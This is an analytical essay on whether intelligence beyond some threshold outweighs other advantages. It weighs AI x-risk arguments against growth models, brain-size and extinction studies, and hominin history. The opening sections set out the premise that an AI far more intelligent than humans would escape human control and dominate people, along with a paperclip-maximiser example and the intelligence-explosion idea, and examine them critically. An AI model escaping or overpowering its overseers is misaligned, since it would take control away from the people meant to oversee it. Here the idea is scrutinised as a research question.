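# Does a Threshold Exist Beyond Which Intelligence Outweighs Other Factors?

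## What would it mean for intelligence to outweigh everything else?

Whether wild chimpanzees survive another century depends largely on what people do about logging, hunting and disease, and nothing chimpanzees do has a comparable effect on people. The common explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Introductions to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with this example and generalize that if people make something more intelligent than themselves, it will triumph over them.

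Katja Grace (2022) challenges that rule with another pair of animals in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, yet they "do not rule gnats" and have no obviously greater control over the environment. So a large lead in intelligence does not always come with domination.

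A threshold is a value of some quantity at which its relation to an outcome changes in kind or sharply in strength. A threshold in intelligence would reconcile the cases of humans and elephants. Perhaps a lead in intelligence decides everything only above a certain level, and humans are above that level while elephants are below it. But there may be no such level. Humans may owe their position to something besides intelligence, and elephants may never have competed with gnats.

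### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to solve varied and novel problems, and refers to a single individual's ability unless stated otherwise. Collective intelligence is the problem-solving ability of a connected group, including what the group has inherited from earlier members. For example, no engineer could make an airliner from ore and crude oil alone, but a few large companies can with the help of their suppliers and a century of other people's designs.

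Other definitions are broader. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on more than seventy definitions to arrive at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That wording suits many purposes but not this one, because success in reaching goals also depends on money, strength and friends. If "intelligence" means whatever lets an agent achieve its goals, then it outweighs everything else by definition.

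Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, found a related ambiguity in the standard argument that AI could end humanity. One premise is that AI far more intelligent than humans is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Here "intelligence" means general intelligence, roughly more of what humans have. The other premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and there the word means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal an agent has. Müller and Cannon think these differ because a generally intelligent agent can consider whether its goal is worth pursuing. An adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. A chess program that only optimises its moves can't reconsider its goal in this way. The two philosophers conclude that an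 argument that switches between the two meanings is invalid.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that all intelligence can count as instrumental, since it is hard to name any part of it that does not serve some goal. An agent that reflects on its goal needs a standard to judge it by, and that standard is the goal it already has. If a machine built to maximise paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger machine threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal. There might also be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey, though he doubts it.

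This dispute is mostly about ethics, but it also bears on whether a very intelligent party would want to dominate others. It might reason its way out of that desire if Müller and Cannon are right, whereas Häggström's view implies that greater intelligence usually leaves a party's goals unchanged and makes it better at achieving them. On either view, intelligence provides a capacity, and what the party wants determines whether that capacity affects anyone else.

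The phrase "beyond some level of intelligence" also implies that intelligence has levels. Häggström treats intelligence as having many dimensions, and counts an agent as having become more intelligent only if it improves on at least one of them and gets worse on none. By that rule, many pairs of different animals can't be ranked. Bats, for example, interpret sonar better than people do, but people are better at other things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weight all those goals and environments into one scale or a "definitive threshold". One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give it a very different score.

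That is a serious objection to putting a number on the threshold. It is a weaker objection to comparisons in which one party is better at nearly every problem over which they conflict. Humans and chimpanzees almost fit this description.

### What counts as winning

Biologists measure success by reproductive fitness, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect to leave. Gnats do very well by that standard. Impact is the degree to which a species, group or individual changes its surroundings and the fate of others. Control is narrower, because it means steering those changes towards some end. The cyanobacteria that filled the early atmosphere with oxygen had more impact than almost any animal since, but they had no intelligence and no control over anything. Grace adds that control is a vague notion and is not zero-sum, so one party can gain it without another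 losing any. For example, a vaccine gives people control over a disease without taking control from anyone else.

Within a single lineage too, an ability's effect on fitness can differ from its eventual impact. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), examined an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about why chimpanzees never acquired technology. Natural selection works mainly through the offspring of individuals. A chimpanzee that passes a skill on to the next generation barely benefits, even if the group would benefit enormously over a thousand generations. Abilities with a huge eventual impact can therefore go undeveloped for millions of years because they bring so little reproductive benefit at first.

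In the discussion under Ngo's essay, Rohin Shah described someone who studies physics for years, then needs abstract algebra for a problem in relativity and picks it up quickly. Their skill in algebra jumps, even though their skill in physics has grown steadily. Human impact could likewise have shot up while intelligence and fitness rose smoothly, so anyone who reports a jump has to say which quantity jumped.

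### Three different claims

People who say that intelligence eventually outweighs everything else may mean that impact jumps at some level of intelligence. On this view, which we can call the jump claim, a species just below that level changes its surroundings little, while a species just above it transforms them.

People who say intelligence outweighs everything else may instead have a contest in mind. The compensation claim is that, beyond some level, a lead in intelligence makes up for any realistic deficit in numbers, strength or wealth. This version matters when someone asks whether a few very intelligent newcomers could overcome a large and well-armed population.

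Or they may mean that growth sustains itself beyond some level. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility for machines in 1965, in a passage that Müller and Cannon quote. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Such an explosion requires each round of improvement to yield at least as much as the one before. If the yields shrink fast enough, the process peters out.

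Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A species might make a jump in impact and still lose to a more numerous rival. A lead in intelligence might make up for poverty without any such jump. Self-sustaining growth could be slow enough for everyone else to adjust since, as Grace points out, a feedback loop is not necessarily fast; technology already helps to improve technology. The contrast between humans and chimpanzees bears most directly on the jump claim, though writers on AI commonly use it to support the other two.

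### A lead at one moment and a lead in growth

Whether intelligence can outweigh everything else depends heavily on how it is assumed to work. In one static model, impact equals intelligence multiplied by resources. A party with ten times its rival's intelligence but one hundredth of its resources has one tenth of its rival's impact, so it loses. With two hundred times the intelligence, it would have twice its rival's impact and win, but it would lose again to a rival with a thousand times its resources.

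This model has no threshold, since a large enough deficit in resources can cancel any lead in intelligence. The compensation claim therefore depends entirely on what counts as "realistic". It holds if leads in intelligence can grow larger than any deficit in resources that occurs in practice. Multiplying the factors is also an assumption, and "ten times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning.

Now suppose that intelligence works by making resources grow faster. The smaller party starts with one thousandth of its rival's resources, but its continuously compounded annual growth rate is higher by d. After t years it has e^(dt)/1000 times its rival's resources, so it catches up after ln(1000)/d years, or about 6.9/d.

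| Lead in annual growth rate (d) | Years to make up a thousandfold deficit | Years to make up a millionfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 69,000 | about 138,000 |
| 0.01 | 691 | 1,382 |
| 0.05 | 138 | 276 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 28 |

A millionfold deficit takes only twice as long to make up as a thousandfold one. Starting resources, which determined the outcome in the static model, now affect only when the deficit is made up.

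Ecologists have long known this result. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) illustrates it with an imaginary savings bank that has only two depositors and pays one 2 percent interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to their savings. The depositor with the higher rate eventually has all the money, however small the difference between the rates. The confiscations represent the limits of food and shelter, and the interest rates represent how efficiently two species produce offspring.

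A party with a lasting advantage in growth eventually wins, even without a threshold. If the more intelligent side eventually won, that is therefore poor evidence for a threshold, because a slight advantage at any level of intelligence would have produced the same result. Evidence for a threshold would have to come from something else, such as a growth advantage that suddenly widened.

This depends heavily on the lead lasting, though. With a lead of 0.05, the smaller party takes 138 years to catch up, and halfway through it still has only about one thirty-second of its rival's resources. Throughout that time it must avoid being robbed, copied or conquered. If the lead starts at 0.05 but halves every fifty years, perhaps because the rival learns the newcomer's methods, the smaller party never gets beyond about one twenty-seventh of its rival's resources, even though it always grows faster.

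Hardin's principle also has conditions. It applies to two populations that do not interbreed, that share a territory, and that occupy the same niche, meaning they get what they need to live in the same way. Elephants and gnats have such different niches that greater intelligence gives elephants no competitive advantage over gnats. This explains the gnat case without a threshold. It explains the chimpanzee case less well, because chimpanzees and humans also live differently, yet humans seem to have gained power over chimpanzees by spreading into the niches of other species.

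People can also foresee exclusion and prevent it. In Hardin's business examples, a firm that fears losing to a stronger competitor forms a cartel, lobbies for protective laws or sells a slightly different product, and the public passes laws against monopolies.

### Charlotte and David

Grace separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is that if Charlotte has more overall control than David today, she will have a still larger share of it tomorrow. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent than David, she will end up with the greater share of control even if David has more of everything else, including money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness, and freedom from discrimination. Grace calls both ideas questionable and knows of no reason to expect greater intelligence to outweigh other advantages over time.

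The idea that control brings more control has some support. Hardin observed that monopoly breeds power, which then acts to extend the monopoly. But if control does compound this way, it favours David. Suppose Charlotte's intelligence adds five percentage points a year to her growth, while David's thousandfold wealth adds six to his, because he can hire clever people and help write the laws. David pulls further ahead every year, and Charlotte's intelligence never closes the gap. If his wealth adds only three points, she gains on him by at least two points a year and draws level within about 350 years.

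So the two ideas conflict as often as they support each other, and which one prevails depends on two rates that somebody would have to measure. Grace's doubt shows that any argument that goes straight from Charlotte being more intelligent to her being in charge is missing a premise, but it does not show that Charlotte loses.

### Wallace's version of 1864

The idea that mind at some point takes over from other advantages is nearly as old as the theory of evolution. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, gave an early version of it in *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man* (1864), which he read to the Anthropological Society of London on 1 March that year. The online *History of Medicine* bibliography repeats a description of the paper as the first attempt to connect natural selection with the evolution of human races, a subject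 Darwin avoided in print until 1871.

Wallace argued that selection acts so strongly on animals because each must do everything for itself, so a slight injury or a few days' illness can kill it. People feed their sick and divide their labour, so a slow runner can fish while the swift ones hunt. They can also adapt to new conditions without changing their bodies. When an ice age comes, animals must grow thicker fur or die, whereas people make warmer clothes and build better houses. A predator that has to switch from sheep to buffalo needs stronger claws, but hunters can sharpen their spears, dig a pitfall or join forces. Wallace concluded that once these abilities had developed far enough, selection would leave the human body "almost stationary" while preserving and accumulating every slight improvement of the mind.

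Wallace's argument comes closest to the compensation claim, since mind makes up for being naked, slow and weak. But he did not credit intelligence alone. He gave equal weight to sympathy and moral feeling, which lead people to share food and save the wounded, and which have as much to do with living in groups as with solving problems. He also wavered over whether there was a threshold. In some passages, everything changes "from the moment" when mind takes over, or when someone first wears a skin, makes a spear or sows a seed. Archaeologists now place these inventions hundreds of thousands of years apart. In other passages, the body becomes fixed "just in proportion as" the human faculties develop, which describes a gradual change.

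The theory's prediction about bodies was wrong. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, for example, spread among herding peoples within the last ten thousand years. Wallace himself backed away from part of the theory within a few years of proposing it, announcing that natural selection could not fully account for the higher human faculties, such as mathematical and artistic ability (Smith, 1992, *Alfred Russel Wallace on Spiritualism, Man, and Evolution*).

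The worst part of the paper is its application to living people. Wallace attributed the deaths of Indigenous populations under European colonisation to the superiority of European minds and bodies, but he inferred intelligence from who was winning, without measuring it. Hardin saw similar circular reasoning in his own field, where an ecologist who finds two similar species living side by side can always suppose that they differ in some unnoticed way. Likewise, whenever the more intelligent side loses, a believer in a threshold can say that its lead must have been too small.

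Avoiding this circularity requires a measure of intelligence that does not depend on the outcome. The usual measure across species is relative brain size, which is brain size compared with what is expected for an animal of that body size. Raw size doesn't work, because an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. Relative size is also a rough proxy, since brains control senses and muscles too, but biologists can measure it without knowing which species prospered.

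## Do species with larger brains survive and spread better?

If intelligence helps animals in general, species with large brains for their bodies should outlast their relatives and settle new places more easily. The usual explanation of why this would happen is the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Behaviour can change much faster than bodies evolve, so an animal that learns fast and tries new things may survive a drought or a change of climate that kills less flexible ones. The biologist Eric Abelson, in Stanford's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk*, gives the example of an animal that cannot grow dense fur when the land turns colder but can build a warmer nest or spend more time in the sun. Wallace argued much the same about people in an ice age.

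Large brains also have disadvantages. An adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses nearly 20 percent of its energy. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) report in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* that mammals with large brains for their size have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and bear fewer of them at a time. A large brain may therefore help each animal live longer while slowing the rate at which the population replaces its dead.

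Some biologists expect fluctuating environments to produce smaller brains, because animals that periodically run short of food can't get enough energy to maintain large ones. *Geographic Variation in Organ Size in a Toad* contrasts this idea, the expensive brain hypothesis, with the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Both may be right about different animals. Large-brained birds are unusually common in cold, seasonal places, but *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* notes that grouse, which have small brains, stay through the same winters. Grouse can live on buds and conifer needles, which are poor food but easy to find.

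Comparisons between species can't show that larger brains cause smaller families, but a breeding experiment can come closer. In an experiment published in 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred some lines of guppies, a small freshwater fish, for large brains and others for small brains. Within two generations, the lines differed by about 9 percent in brain size. Large-brained females did better on a test of learning to tell numbers apart, but the large-brained lines produced 19 percent fewer offspring. When the same research group later put guppies in artificial streams with a predatory fish, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference among males.

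If nothing else differed, the young of the large-brained line would have to be about 23 percent more likely to survive and breed to make up for a loss of 19 percent. Without any such gain, the line would fall to about an eighth of its rival's numbers in ten generations.

### Is a larger brain a better problem-solver?

Relative brain size is useful here only if it tracks intelligence, and the evidence that it does is mixed. When experimenters gave zoo carnivores baited puzzle boxes scaled to their bodies, species with larger relative brains opened them more often. But relative brain size only weakly predicted self-control scores in a large comparison of mammals and birds, which tested, for instance, whether an animal would reach around a transparent barrier for food instead of bumping into it. Absolute brain size predicted them better. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*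 (2026) cites that result as a reason to doubt relative brain size as a measure of cognition. Robert Deaner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about non-human primates in 2007.

Neuron counts help explain some cases where brain size doesn't match ability. Ravens do very well on many tests with a brain of about 15 grams, but their neurons are so densely packed that they have as many in the forebrain as some monkeys with much larger brains. African elephants have about 257 billion neurons to a human's 86 billion, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. But neuron counts don't explain every case. The long-finned pilot whale has roughly twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a person, and nobody has shown that pilot whales solve problems better than people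 do.

Biologists have counted neurons in too few species to use the counts in large studies of survival. Nearly all of those studies use relative brain size instead, so a weak result may mean either that intelligence does not help much or that relative brain size is a poor measure of it.

### Animals in new places

People have released mammals all over the world, for hunting, for fur or by accident, and the records are a rough natural experiment. In *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) gathered more than 440 introductions of 66 species whose brains had been measured. They counted an introduction as successful if it left a lasting population, and excluded any less than twenty years old. About three quarters succeeded.

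Species with larger brains relative to their body size succeeded more often. This remained true when the researchers accounted for region, kinship between species and the number of habitat types a species uses. Kinship matters because a dozen deer species that inherited their brain size from one ancestor are not independent pieces of evidence. Daniel Sol had earlier found the same pattern in birds, first in New Zealand and then worldwide.

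However, the number of animals released was an even more reliable predictor than brain size. Absolute brain size had no detectable effect, although it predicted self-control in the laboratory, so the trait that helps animals settle may differ somewhat from the one experimenters test. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* partly addresses this problem by measuring how innovative each species is in its behaviour instead of using brain size. Among 247 introduced bird species, the more innovative ones were more likely to establish themselves.

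Results for other animals vary. *Smart Moves*, a study of amphibians and reptiles that people had moved, reports that species with larger brains for their body size did better in six of seven regions but worse in Australasia, perhaps because food there is too scarce to support large brains. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that fecundity and parental investment mattered among 39 introduced fish species, but brain size did not. Parrots are a useful case because they are all fairly clever. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no sign that larger-brained parrots were more likely to breed in the United States. The only significant factor was how long ago people had first introduced them.

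Birds that reach islands unaided don't fit the prediction either. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (Sayol, Downing and colleagues, 2018) found that the ancestors of successful colonists had brains no larger than those of birds that stayed on the continents. Small-brained pigeons and rails are common colonists, as are large-brained crows and parrots. Island birds do have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but they mostly evolved them after arriving, so looking only at living island birds could easily give the false impression that larger brains helped them settle there.

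### The fossil record

Studies of species introductions cover only a few decades, but the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes Abelson's study of 224 carnivore species over a period from 40 million to 12,000 years ago. For most species, such as one the size of a weasel, doubling brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time. In the largest tenth of species by body size, it made little difference.

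That exception suggests that the advantage of a larger brain depends on the other pressures an animal faces. Large carnivores need a lot of prey and land, and intelligence plausibly helps little once either runs out. They may also have faced early competition from the human lineage. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) found in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* that large carnivores there died out faster as hominin brains grew.

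Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 50 species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 that survived. Most of the world's giant land mammals disappeared in this period. At a given body size, the survivors had brains 83 percent larger on average. But the extinct species included many giant sloths, armadillo relatives and marsupials, which belong to small-brained groups. Comparing species within their taxonomic orders reduces the difference to 53 percent, and a full correction for ancestry reduces it to 14 percent. Brain size still helped to predict which species died out, but body size was the main predictor. A model with body size and ancestry had an R² of 0.81, and adding brain size raised this to 0.84.

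The evidence for birds is weaker. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* (Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby, 2026) compared 426 species that died out before 1500 with more than 10,000 others and found no significant role for relative brain size. Weight had a large effect. On islands, the model gives a 100-gram bird about a 13 percent chance of having gone extinct and a 10-kilogram bird about 89 percent. But researchers have brain measurements for only about 4 percent of the extinct species, and Lemoine and colleagues filled in the rest from each bird's closest relative. That method would miss the differences between close relatives that an effect of intelligence ought to produce.

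### Why large brains now go with danger

In *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals*, Abelson (2016) found that living mammal species with larger brains relative to their body size are more likely to be endangered, especially if their bodies are small.

Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues looked for the reason with path analysis, which tests how well possible chains of cause and effect fit the data. In one such chain, a larger brain leads to a longer pregnancy, which leads to greater vulnerability. They studied 474 mammal species and scored their vulnerability from 0 for "least concern" to 4 for "critically endangered", using the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of threatened species. Chains that left out the brain's effect on reproduction fitted very badly. In the chains that fitted best, larger brains were associated with longer pregnancies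 and later weaning, which in turn were associated with greater vulnerability. There was no sign that brain size also had a direct effect, except in primates, where larger brains were directly associated with greater vulnerability.

Finding no sign of a direct effect is only weak evidence that brain size has none. In a separate check with a different statistical method, the estimate of the direct effect had a 95 percent interval from −1.07 to 2.11, on a scale where longer gestation had an effect of 0.49. That range is wide enough to include both a considerable benefit and a considerable harm. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, the estimated direct effect was protective, though not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Large brains may well help these animals avoid hunters, but not enough to make up for having so few young.

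Slow reproduction can make a larger-brained species more vulnerable to hunting. Suppose one species can grow by 30 percent a year when left alone, and another, with a larger brain and slower reproduction, by 5 percent. If hunters then kill a tenth of each population every year, the first still grows by 17 percent a year, but the second shrinks by 5.5 percent a year and halves in about twelve years. If the second species were clever enough to avoid a third of these deaths, it would still decline, but more slowly.

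Other recent studies of living mammals point in different directions. Asanbe (2026) reported in *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* that brain mass was the most consistent predictor of risk across threats from farming to climate change, while body mass had only weak and inconsistent effects. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* reported that threatened species have larger brains than other species among large-bodied marsupials, but smaller brains among small-bodied ones. Abelson found nearly the reverse, with the greatest danger for small-bodied mammals with large brains. However, an earlier stage of Abelson's research had pointed to an advantage for these mammals, according to Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive*. The direct effect of brain size on modern extinction risk is probably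 small enough that the choice of species and method can change whether it appears to raise or lower risk.

Abelson explains the conflict between fossils and living species by arguing that humans have changed what kills animals. A flexible animal can respond to a cooler climate or a new competitor, but no change in behaviour will save a river dolphin from a polluted river. This must be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because humans probably already caused many of the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied, and large-brained mammals were more likely to survive those.

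Studies of living species may miss a benefit of larger brains because they leave out extinct small-brained giants that a larger brain might have saved. *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals* (Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues, 2026) analysed 210 species that had lived at some time in the last 130,000 years. When all of them were included, species with small brains were more likely to have disappeared, whether from the whole tropics, single regions or single forests. When the researchers excluded the extinct species and tested which of the others had vanished from a region or a forest, the effect of brain size was no longer significant.

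The fossil and modern results can both be correct. Larger brains seem to have helped mammals survive over long periods, including the first waves of human hunting. But large-brained mammals reproduce slowly, which is now a handicap for the survivors because people kill them or take their land faster than they can recover. How much intelligence helps an animal survive therefore depends partly on the abilities of the species that most threatens it.

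### Ants, cattle, elephants and gnats

A species can survive but remain rare, and large-brained mammals usually are rare. The University of Reading's *Survival of the thickest* reports that, across hundreds of species, mammals with larger brains tend to have lower local population densities. Among living carnivores, *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size in carnivorans* links larger relative brain size to larger home ranges for individual animals but smaller geographic ranges for species.

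Biomass, the total weight of living tissue, can be compared across all forms of life. The figures below count only the carbon in that tissue. The ant figure comes from a 2022 estimate by Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues, and the others come from a 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues. The true figure for bacteria could be several times larger or smaller.

| Group | Biomass (millions of tonnes of carbon) |
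|---|---|
| Bacteria | about 70,000 |
| Livestock | about 100 |
| Humans | about 60 |
| Ants | about 12 |
| Wild mammals | about 7 |

Bacteria, which have no neurons, outweigh humans by about a thousand to one. There are around 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person, and together they outweigh all wild mammals. If success is measured by total mass, intelligence looks like a minor specialization of a few rare animals.

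Humans are the exception among large animals, and their rise is recent. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2025 that wild mammals in 1850 weighed about as much as people and their domestic mammals combined, with each group at roughly 200 million tonnes of live weight. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while the total for people and their domestic mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. Human brains did not change noticeably between 1850 and 2025, so individual intelligence can't explain why this shift happened then.

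Livestock show that a species can succeed by total weight while having little control. Cattle are among the most successful mammals ever by that measure, because people feed and protect them in order to eat them. Sol and colleagues mention that domestic animals tend to have smaller brains than their wild ancestors.

This also helps to interpret Grace's example of elephants and gnats, which challenged the idea that the more intelligent party ends up in charge. Intelligence has probably helped elephants. Dembitzer and colleagues suggest that large brains are one reason today's elephant species survived when the American mastodon, a relative with a smaller brain for its size, did not. But an elephant pregnancy lasts about 22 months and usually produces one calf, whereas a fungus gnat can lay over a hundred eggs that become adults within about a month. Perhaps half a million elephants are left,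 and their future depends far more on ivory hunters than on their own intelligence.

Elephants have a large impact on their surroundings because they push over trees and dig waterholes that other animals use, but this is due more to their weight of several tonnes than to their intelligence. They can't use their intelligence to control gnats. An elephant can throw dust over its back to keep insects off, but it can't drain a marsh or make an insecticide. People can do both, yet mosquitoes are still abundant. A lead in intelligence therefore does not bring control by itself, although comparing elephants with gnats can't show what happens between species that compete.

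### Is there a threshold among other animals?

If survival or impact rose sharply above a certain brain size, a graph of either against brain size should bend there. Nobody has found such a bend, though nobody seems to have looked very hard. Sol, Gonzalez-Voyer, Dembitzer, Schowanek and their colleagues all fitted models in which a given proportional increase in brain size has the same effect in small brains as in large ones. Such a model can detect a slope but would hide a threshold. Of these studies, only Abelson's found a change of slope, among the fossil carnivores, where the benefit of a larger brain disappears at large body sizes.

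Great apes, our closest relatives, offer a cruder test. If the benefits of intelligence began to climb steeply somewhat below the human level, great apes should be doing unusually well for animals that breed so slowly. The Red List classes every great ape species except humans as endangered or critically endangered, and primates are the only order in which Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found a direct link between larger brains and greater vulnerability. The test is partly unfair because apes share their forests with humans. But in the millions of years before modern humans existed, apes never spread beyond the warmer parts of Africa and Eurasia.

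Several species of dolphin have larger relative brains than chimpanzees, but they have not transformed the sea. Perhaps this is because they lack hands, or because they cannot use fire underwater. In that case, an intelligence threshold, if there is one, only matters to animals that already have the right body. Whether other lineages could cross it is a separate question about convergent evolution. Among animals with hands, there are no living species to study between gorillas, whose brains weigh about 500 grams, and humans, whose brains weigh about 1,350 grams. The species that once filled that gap were all hominins, and they are all extinct.

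## When did the human lineage begin to displace other species?

Four million years ago, hominins had brains smaller than 500 cubic centimetres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. By 300,000 years ago, some had brains as large as ours, which average about 1,350 cubic centimetres. If a species' impact jumps at some level of intelligence between an ape's and a human's, the human lineage must have crossed that level, and its bones and tools may help show when.

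*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the evidence for most of the tool and fire dates in this table. All the early figures are approximate.

| Years ago | Typical brain volume (cm³) | Tools and fire | Range and population | Large animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | 400–500 | Oldest known stone tools | Africa only | Carnivores in East Africa near their most diverse |
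| 1.8 million | 600–900 | First handaxes | Africa and parts of Eurasia | Large carnivores there in decline |
| 780,000 | 900–1,200 | Clear evidence of fire use | Africa and much of Eurasia | Decline continues |
| 300,000 | 1,200–1,500 | Wooden spears, carefully prepared stone cores | *Homo sapiens* in Africa, Neanderthals in Eurasia | Most giant mammals still alive |
| 50,000 to 10,000 | about 1,400 | Sewing needles, bows | Every continent but Antarctica; a few million people by the end | Most giant mammals outside Africa die out |
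| 250 | about 1,350 | Steam engines | About 800 million people | Whaling and the fur trade spread worldwide |

The oldest known tools are unlikely to be the first ever made, and Key estimates statistically that toolmaking began about 3.9 million years ago. Fire use may also be older than the table's date, since some sites have possible traces from 1.5 to 1 million years ago.

The human lineage was rare for most of its history, though population is the hardest measure to estimate. Genetic differences among living people are consistent with an average of only about 10,000 breeding adults over much of the last million years. The true number of hominins was higher, because many left no descendants. Still, chimpanzees are more genetically varied than people, which suggests that their ancestors were more numerous than ours.

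Brains also reached their modern size long before people had much effect on the world. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, held brains of roughly 1,400 cubic centimetres. Farming began less than 12,000 years ago, so our species has spent 96 percent of its existence without it. Industry has existed for less than a thousandth of our species' history.

One reply is that the brain's organisation also matters, and may have changed after the brain stopped growing. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the human braincase took on its present rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Even so, farming began more than 20,000 years after that. People then took it up independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of each other, although their ancestors had lived apart for much longer. A warmer, steadier climate or accumulated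 knowledge could explain that timing, but a change in the brain could explain it only if it happened separately in each place.

### Carnivores in East Africa

Hominins could have displaced other animals long before they farmed. Bears, sabre-toothed cats and giant otters once lived in East Africa alongside the ancestors of today's lions and hyenas. Faurby and colleagues investigated why so many of these carnivores disappeared, using 279 fossil occurrences of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. Only nine of those species still live in the region.

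They divided the species at a body weight of 21 kilograms. Smaller carnivores mostly eat many small animals, each of which takes little time to catch and eat. Larger ones depend on occasional big kills, so they lose far more food when a competitor drives them off a carcass. Competition from hominins should therefore have hurt large carnivores most, while a change in climate should have affected both groups.

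The fossils fit that prediction. The extinction rate of large carnivores rose sharply over four million years, while that of small carnivores showed no sign of changing. Faurby and colleagues then compared models that tied the extinction rate to temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover or average hominin brain volume. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model accounts for the data than another. On the logarithmic scale that such studies usually use, a value below 2 is weak evidence and a value above 10 is very strong evidence. The models based on brain volume and forest cover each outperformed those based on temperature and rainfall by more than 10.

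Faurby and colleagues also tested explicitly for a threshold, which is rare in this literature. They asked whether brain size began to matter only once the average hominin brain had reached a certain volume. Their threshold model keeps the extinction rate constant until a date estimated from the fossils, then lets it depend on brain volume. This model did worse than one in which the rate rose linearly with brain volume throughout, by log Bayes factors of 2.29 to 6.25. Models in which the rate jumped at one or more dates, whatever the reason, also did worse than the linear model.

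This is evidence against a jump, but it isn't strong. Faurby and colleagues call the lowest of those values only moderate support. They have about three fossil occurrences per species, which is not much data for detecting a bend in a curve. Hominin brains also grew slowly until about two million years ago and faster afterwards, so a straight-line model predicts little change in extinctions before that date, much as a threshold model would.

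The larger problem is that East Africa was losing its forests while hominin brains grew. The two trends match so closely (R² = 0.87) that the fossils alone can't show which of them mattered. Faurby and colleagues therefore studied living animals, dividing Africa into squares of about 9,000 square kilometres and looking for what predicts the share of carnivore species in each square that are large. That share was lower in wetter squares and in squares with a heavier human footprint, a measure based on factors such as roads, farmland and settlement. Forest cover had only a slight effect, and its direction depended on the statistical method. When the researchers applied these relationships to past climates and vegetation, they predicted an almost constant share of large carnivores, but the actual share fell steadily.

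North America is another useful check because its forests also shrank over the last few million years, but hominins were absent until near the end of that period. Large species made up 34 to 37 percent of North American carnivores before the ice ages and 42 to 43 percent during them.

These checks make it less likely that forest loss caused the extinctions, but they don't show that hominins did. A road network is a poor stand-in for a scattered population of small-brained scavengers. Today's large carnivores also descend from the species that survived, so they may respond to forest differently from those that died out.

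*The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens* (Faith, Rowan and colleagues, 2020) reviews the claims that early hominins killed off large African mammals and rejects them. It concludes that the claims rest on problematic analysis and weaken considerably when long-term changes in environment and evolution are taken into account. It finds no compelling evidence that hominins reduced Africa's animal diversity before our species appeared. An earlier paper co-written by a member of Faurby's team, *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness* (Werdelin and Lewis, 2013), attributes the decline in carnivore diversity partly to a fall in the rate at which new species arose. This is one reason for caution, because hominins stealing carcasses would explain such a fall less readily than it would explain extinctions.

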